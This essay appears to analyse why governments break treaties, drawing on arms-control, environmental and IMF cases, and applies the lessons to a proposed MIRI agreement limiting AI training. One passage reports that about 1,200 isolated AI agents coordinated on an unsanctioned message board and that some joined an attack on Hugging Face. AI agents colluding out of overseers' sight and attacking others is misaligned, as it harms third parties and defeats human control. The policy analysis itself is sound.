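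Russian scientists later disclosed that Soviet whaling fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. Compliance figures include only detected violations, so they can understate how often governments break a treaty.

### Governments that can't keep their promises

Abram Chayes was the US State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, and Antonia Handler Chayes was later under secretary of the Air Force. They believe that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules out of routine, and most governments feel some obligation to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this assumption. For example, it isn't clear how to score Iraq's compliance, since it invaded Iran and Kuwait but left Turkey and Jordan alone.

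They offer three other explanations for apparent violations: unclear wording, weak capacity, and the time that large changes take.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, shows how governments use unclear wording. It required early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, where their legality was arguable, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one about 700 kilometres from the border, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and eventually admitted that this was a breach. The US Defense Department, for its part, judged whether tests of space-based defences were legal in the 1980s by using rules it kept secret from the Soviet Union.

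An AI treaty would have similar gaps. War on the Rocks notes that a developer could spread a training run across several firms or countries, which would make it hard to add up the computation and decide who was responsible. Each government could then claim that the part on its territory was below the limit.

Governments often lack the capacity to carry out even simple treaty duties. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half the members had fully met its requirement to report their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Rich countries fail too, as when Iraq's nuclear programme bought equipment before 1991 from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries controlled such exports.

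Many governments also never pass the necessary laws. Around 2020, more than 20 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, about 60% of its parties had reported to the OPCW that their laws covered all the main measures it asks for. Roughly a fifth had reported covering some of them, and the rest had reported none. Such gaps can be deadly. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, Japan had no law against making it. Japan had signed the convention in January 1993 but had not yet ratified it, so it had broken no treaty. Parliament passed a law against making sarin in April 1995.

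Governments would probably need more time to comply with an AI treaty than MIRI's draft allows. The draft gives them 120 days to move chips into declared facilities, and many countries would have to create a regulator first.

An AI company may be unable to control its own systems, so a government could pass the right law and give the right order, and the company could still fail to carry it out. Chayes and Chayes did not have to consider this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

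These explanations don't cover every failure that appears to be in good faith. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, has clear wording and gave governments enough time. Some still missed their targets, and those with more political capacity did no better than the rest.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive considerable non-compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the missile-defence treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute over Krasnoyarsk. Chayes and Chayes expect governments to be less tolerant when the stakes are higher. AI may be an extreme case, because if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single violation could cause human extinction and 99% compliance would not be enough.

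### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance mostly shows that treaties require little. They give the example of a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after the school board cuts its rehearsals by 75%. The rehearsals might have been useless, but the orchestra might also have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties they expect to keep.

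They call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, deeper treaties need stronger punishment. A simple version of the reasoning supposes that a state gains G by cheating once and then loses L in each period of punishment. If a loss one period later counts for 95% as much as a loss today, N periods of punishment deter the state when:

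G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^N)

Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating is at most about 1.85 times L, the loss from each period of punishment, and even permanent punishment works only if the gain is at most 19 times L. In an example with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues find that two periods of punishment can support a 5% cut in tariffs. No punishment, however long, can support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

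A government that expected a lasting lead in AI would see a very large G, and perhaps a small L if its AI made it less dependent on other countries' trade and chips. War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion about joining a treaty: a leading state that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring, while the state behind it may welcome it.

The historical evidence fits the argument fairly well. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms agreement of 1979, had little enforcement, but it also allowed both sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. An accused country could previously block a ruling against it, but under the new World Trade Organization (WTO) a ruling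 took effect unless every member rejected it.

Even this stronger system needed the consent of powerful members. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeal body, and from December 2019 the body had too few to hear appeals. A country that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

The best example in Downs and colleagues of cheating on a deep agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships while the great powers were competing to build them. Japan broke the limits systematically and often secretly, and its cruiser *Atago* exceeded the announced size by 20%. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, although the limit for ships of their type was 33,000. The American case is less clearly cheating, because the United States relied on a convenient interpretation of a clause that allowed extra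 weight for protection against air and submarine attack.

MIRI's agreement would require a very large change from the United States and China but little from most other countries. It would end the training of more powerful models, in which American and Chinese companies have invested heavily. High compliance among 150 governments with no large AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that the two countries that matter most would comply.

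### Whether treaties change behaviour or attract the willing

Measuring a treaty's effect requires knowing what its members would have done without it. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty offers a rare chance to estimate this, because countries can belong to the IMF for years before they accept the article. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary trade and services. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF doesn't directly reward countries for accepting or punish them for declining.

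Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Her explanation was that breaking a public legal promise would damage a government's reputation with investors.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In any given year, 26% of the countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments, compared with 76% of the others. But the change began before they accepted. About four years beforehand, the share of future members with restrictions started to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Article VIII may therefore have screened countries, by admitting governments that already wanted open payments,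 more than it constrained them.

Ordinary statistical methods can adjust for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, but not for a government's private commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country accepts Article VIII, one for restrictions among countries that have accepted, and one for restrictions among the rest. This made it possible to estimate whether the unmeasured influences on acceptance and on restrictions were correlated. For countries that had accepted, the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made them more likely to accept also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of new restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its old ones, and had almost no effect after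 that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If a government removes restrictions early because it is preparing to accept Article VIII, some of that early change is also an effect of the treaty. They also objected that the equation for accepting Article VIII included a marker for the years after a country had accepted, which predicts acceptance perfectly in those years and makes the estimates unreliable.

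They also argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two results. When they reran the new model without correcting for selection, the estimated effect for countries that had just lifted restrictions rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched six-year periods in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year with periods in which a country did not accept it. The matched countries had the same recent record of restrictions and were alike in many other ways, including openness to foreign investment and membership of the world trade system. Of 66 periods, 42 to 47 had a good match. In the year after acceptance, countries that had accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than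 the matched countries, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

That interval includes both a trivial effect and a huge one. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured, which was the original objection. But both sides found that Article VIII had some effect at first. It probably helped governments resist new restrictions for a year or so, though neither analysis gives good evidence that the effect lasted.

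If treaties work mainly by screening out governments that are unlikely to comply, an AI agreement should be hard to join. A government might have to pass its implementing law and register its chips before becoming a party. This would suit most countries, but an agreement would need the United States and China from the start, so it could hardly exclude them for being unready.

### What 224 studies found

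Article VIII is one clause of one financial treaty, but *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on treaties of all kinds. Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases over ten years, examined 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The main analysis combined the 82 better studies.

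In the combined studies, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security had no measurable benefit. An AI agreement would probably be more like a security treaty than a trade treaty, though it could use trade penalties.

Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve a treaty's results. Enforcement included financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for an AI agreement that relied on inspections without penalties. But many of the transparency procedures in existing treaties consist of governments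 reporting on themselves, which is much weaker than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

The effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duty does. The pattern fits screening equally well, since a government that already plans to change its policy may sign at about the time it makes the change.

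The method has several limits:

- The team converted all results to Z-statistics, which divide an effect by its uncertainty. This makes it possible to compare child labour with tariffs, but a small effect in a large sample can score higher than a large effect in a small one.
- It excluded treaties between only two countries, and so left out New START and most of the earlier Soviet-American arms agreements, which are the closest models for a deal between the United States and China.
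- Researchers can't easily count the weapons that governments would have built without a treaty, so a security treaty may work without showing a measurable effect.
- Governments may accept strict enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement, other than those on trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. This goes further than the evidence supports, especially for security treaties, but it is a good reason not to rely on goodwill.

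### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and it has no inspectors. Complying required little change from the United States, which had announced in 1969 that it would give these weapons up, but the Soviet Union would have had to close a large programme.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and later ratified it, but expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and from the mid-1970s much of it was run by Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik,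 one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The Soviet government knew what the treaty required and chose to do the opposite, so unclear wording, weak capacity and lack of time can't explain this case. It probably expected to gain a military advantage without getting caught, and it succeeded for many years.

Biological weapons are easy to hide because ordinary industry uses the same equipment. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. Disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls are others. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, so it is easier to monitor than a fermenter but harder than a missile silo.

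The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying too much on whistleblowers, one of the main sources of evidence in MIRI's plan. Thousands of people knew enough to expose the programme, but no senior scientist reached the West until 1989. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

### New governments and new interests

A government can also make a promise sincerely and leave its successor to break it. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2002 and promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. A Conservative government that took office in 2006 said the target was impossible, and in December 2011 it announced that Canada would leave the treaty. By then emissions had risen to more than 15% above the 1990 level, and the environment minister estimated that staying would cost 14 billion Canadian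 dollars. The country's interests had also changed, because producing oil from tar sands had become a bigger industry. Canada left lawfully, as the United States did when it abandoned the Iran deal, so better inspections would not have helped in either case.

von Stein draws the same lesson from Article VIII. If the conditions that led a government to sign disappear, the legal commitment seems to do little to hold it. AI policy can change quickly even under one leader, as Trump's turn towards "joint guardrails" in November 2026 showed.

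A government's interests may also shift if it comes to depend on the company it has promised to restrain. Its armed forces might use the company's models, or its banks might rely on them to find security flaws. When the US Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, it let approved organisations use the model again before it lifted the wider restrictions. This suggests that it was hard to leave some users without the model. A pause in training would be easier to accept at first because existing models would keep working, but the pressure to end it would grow if the government thought a rival was training a better model.

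### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that these problems make any limit on AI a mistake, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while courts and officials make American companies obey. China is behind in important areas of AI, so it would gain from slowing down the United States. They cite Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also argue that verification would fail because the same model can draft a legal document and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States instead to move as fast as it can and deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

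Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating is strong where a treaty relies on trust, as the Soviet case shows, but their other arguments are weaker. The United States doesn't enforce treaties as automatically as they suppose, since an American company could ignore an international order unless Congress had passed a law requiring compliance. Their points about legal documents and cyberattacks apply more to the use of finished models, which is hard to monitor, than to large training runs, which are harder to hide. They say inspectors can't usefully monitor computing capacity, but their own plan requires the United States to track chips closely enough to keep them out of China, and the government could use the same information to verify a treaty.

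*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States accepted the ban on biological weapons, for example, it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. If advanced AI can do things that no other technology can, governments that agreed to restrict it would be giving up more than they have under any earlier treaty.

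This pattern comes from a small number of cases, so it doesn't prove that such a restriction is impossible. Whether AI lacks a substitute also depends on what a treaty bans. If existing models can provide most of the military benefits that governments want, they could partly substitute for superintelligence, and governments would accept a ban on superintelligence alone more easily than a ban on military AI.

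Emery-Xu and colleagues think the form of international control with the best precedent is a system like the one for nuclear weapons, which limits who has the technology and sets norms for its use. They also want governments to reconsider an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might weaken national sovereignty. They think it is too early to tell which approach is most feasible.

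### Whether fear of a shared catastrophe would help

The usual reply to sceptics is that AI, unlike earlier weapons, might destroy even the winner of the race to build it. A government that shared MIRI's fear of extinction would see nothing to gain by cheating.

Suppose a government thinks its secret project has a probability p of ending in catastrophe. Compared with keeping the agreement, success would bring a benefit V and catastrophe would bring a loss C. Cheating is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)V is greater than pC, which means p must be less than V ÷ (V + C). If the government considers the loss nine times as large as the benefit, it should stop wanting to cheat once p exceeds 10%.

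This calculation depends on the risk that the government perceives. Officials may trust their own engineers to avoid a disaster that a rival would cause by mistake. A government that expects its rival to cheat may also think the catastrophe will happen anyway, so its own compliance would not prevent it. Shared fear of catastrophe would therefore reduce the temptation to cheat but would not remove the need for inspections.

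The Cold War gives the argument some support. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and banned nuclear tests above ground. But the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986, so fear led to agreements that made war less likely long before it led to deep cuts in weapons.

War on the Rocks suggests a modest bargain for AI. The United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them, without limiting how powerful the models could be. Both might accept it if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, and if each thought that rushing to catch up after a surprise would be worse than giving up its own secrecy. The bargain would require fairly little of either government, so each would gain less by cheating than it would under a ban. Each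 government could learn of a dangerous run in the other's territory, but would have no right to have it stopped.
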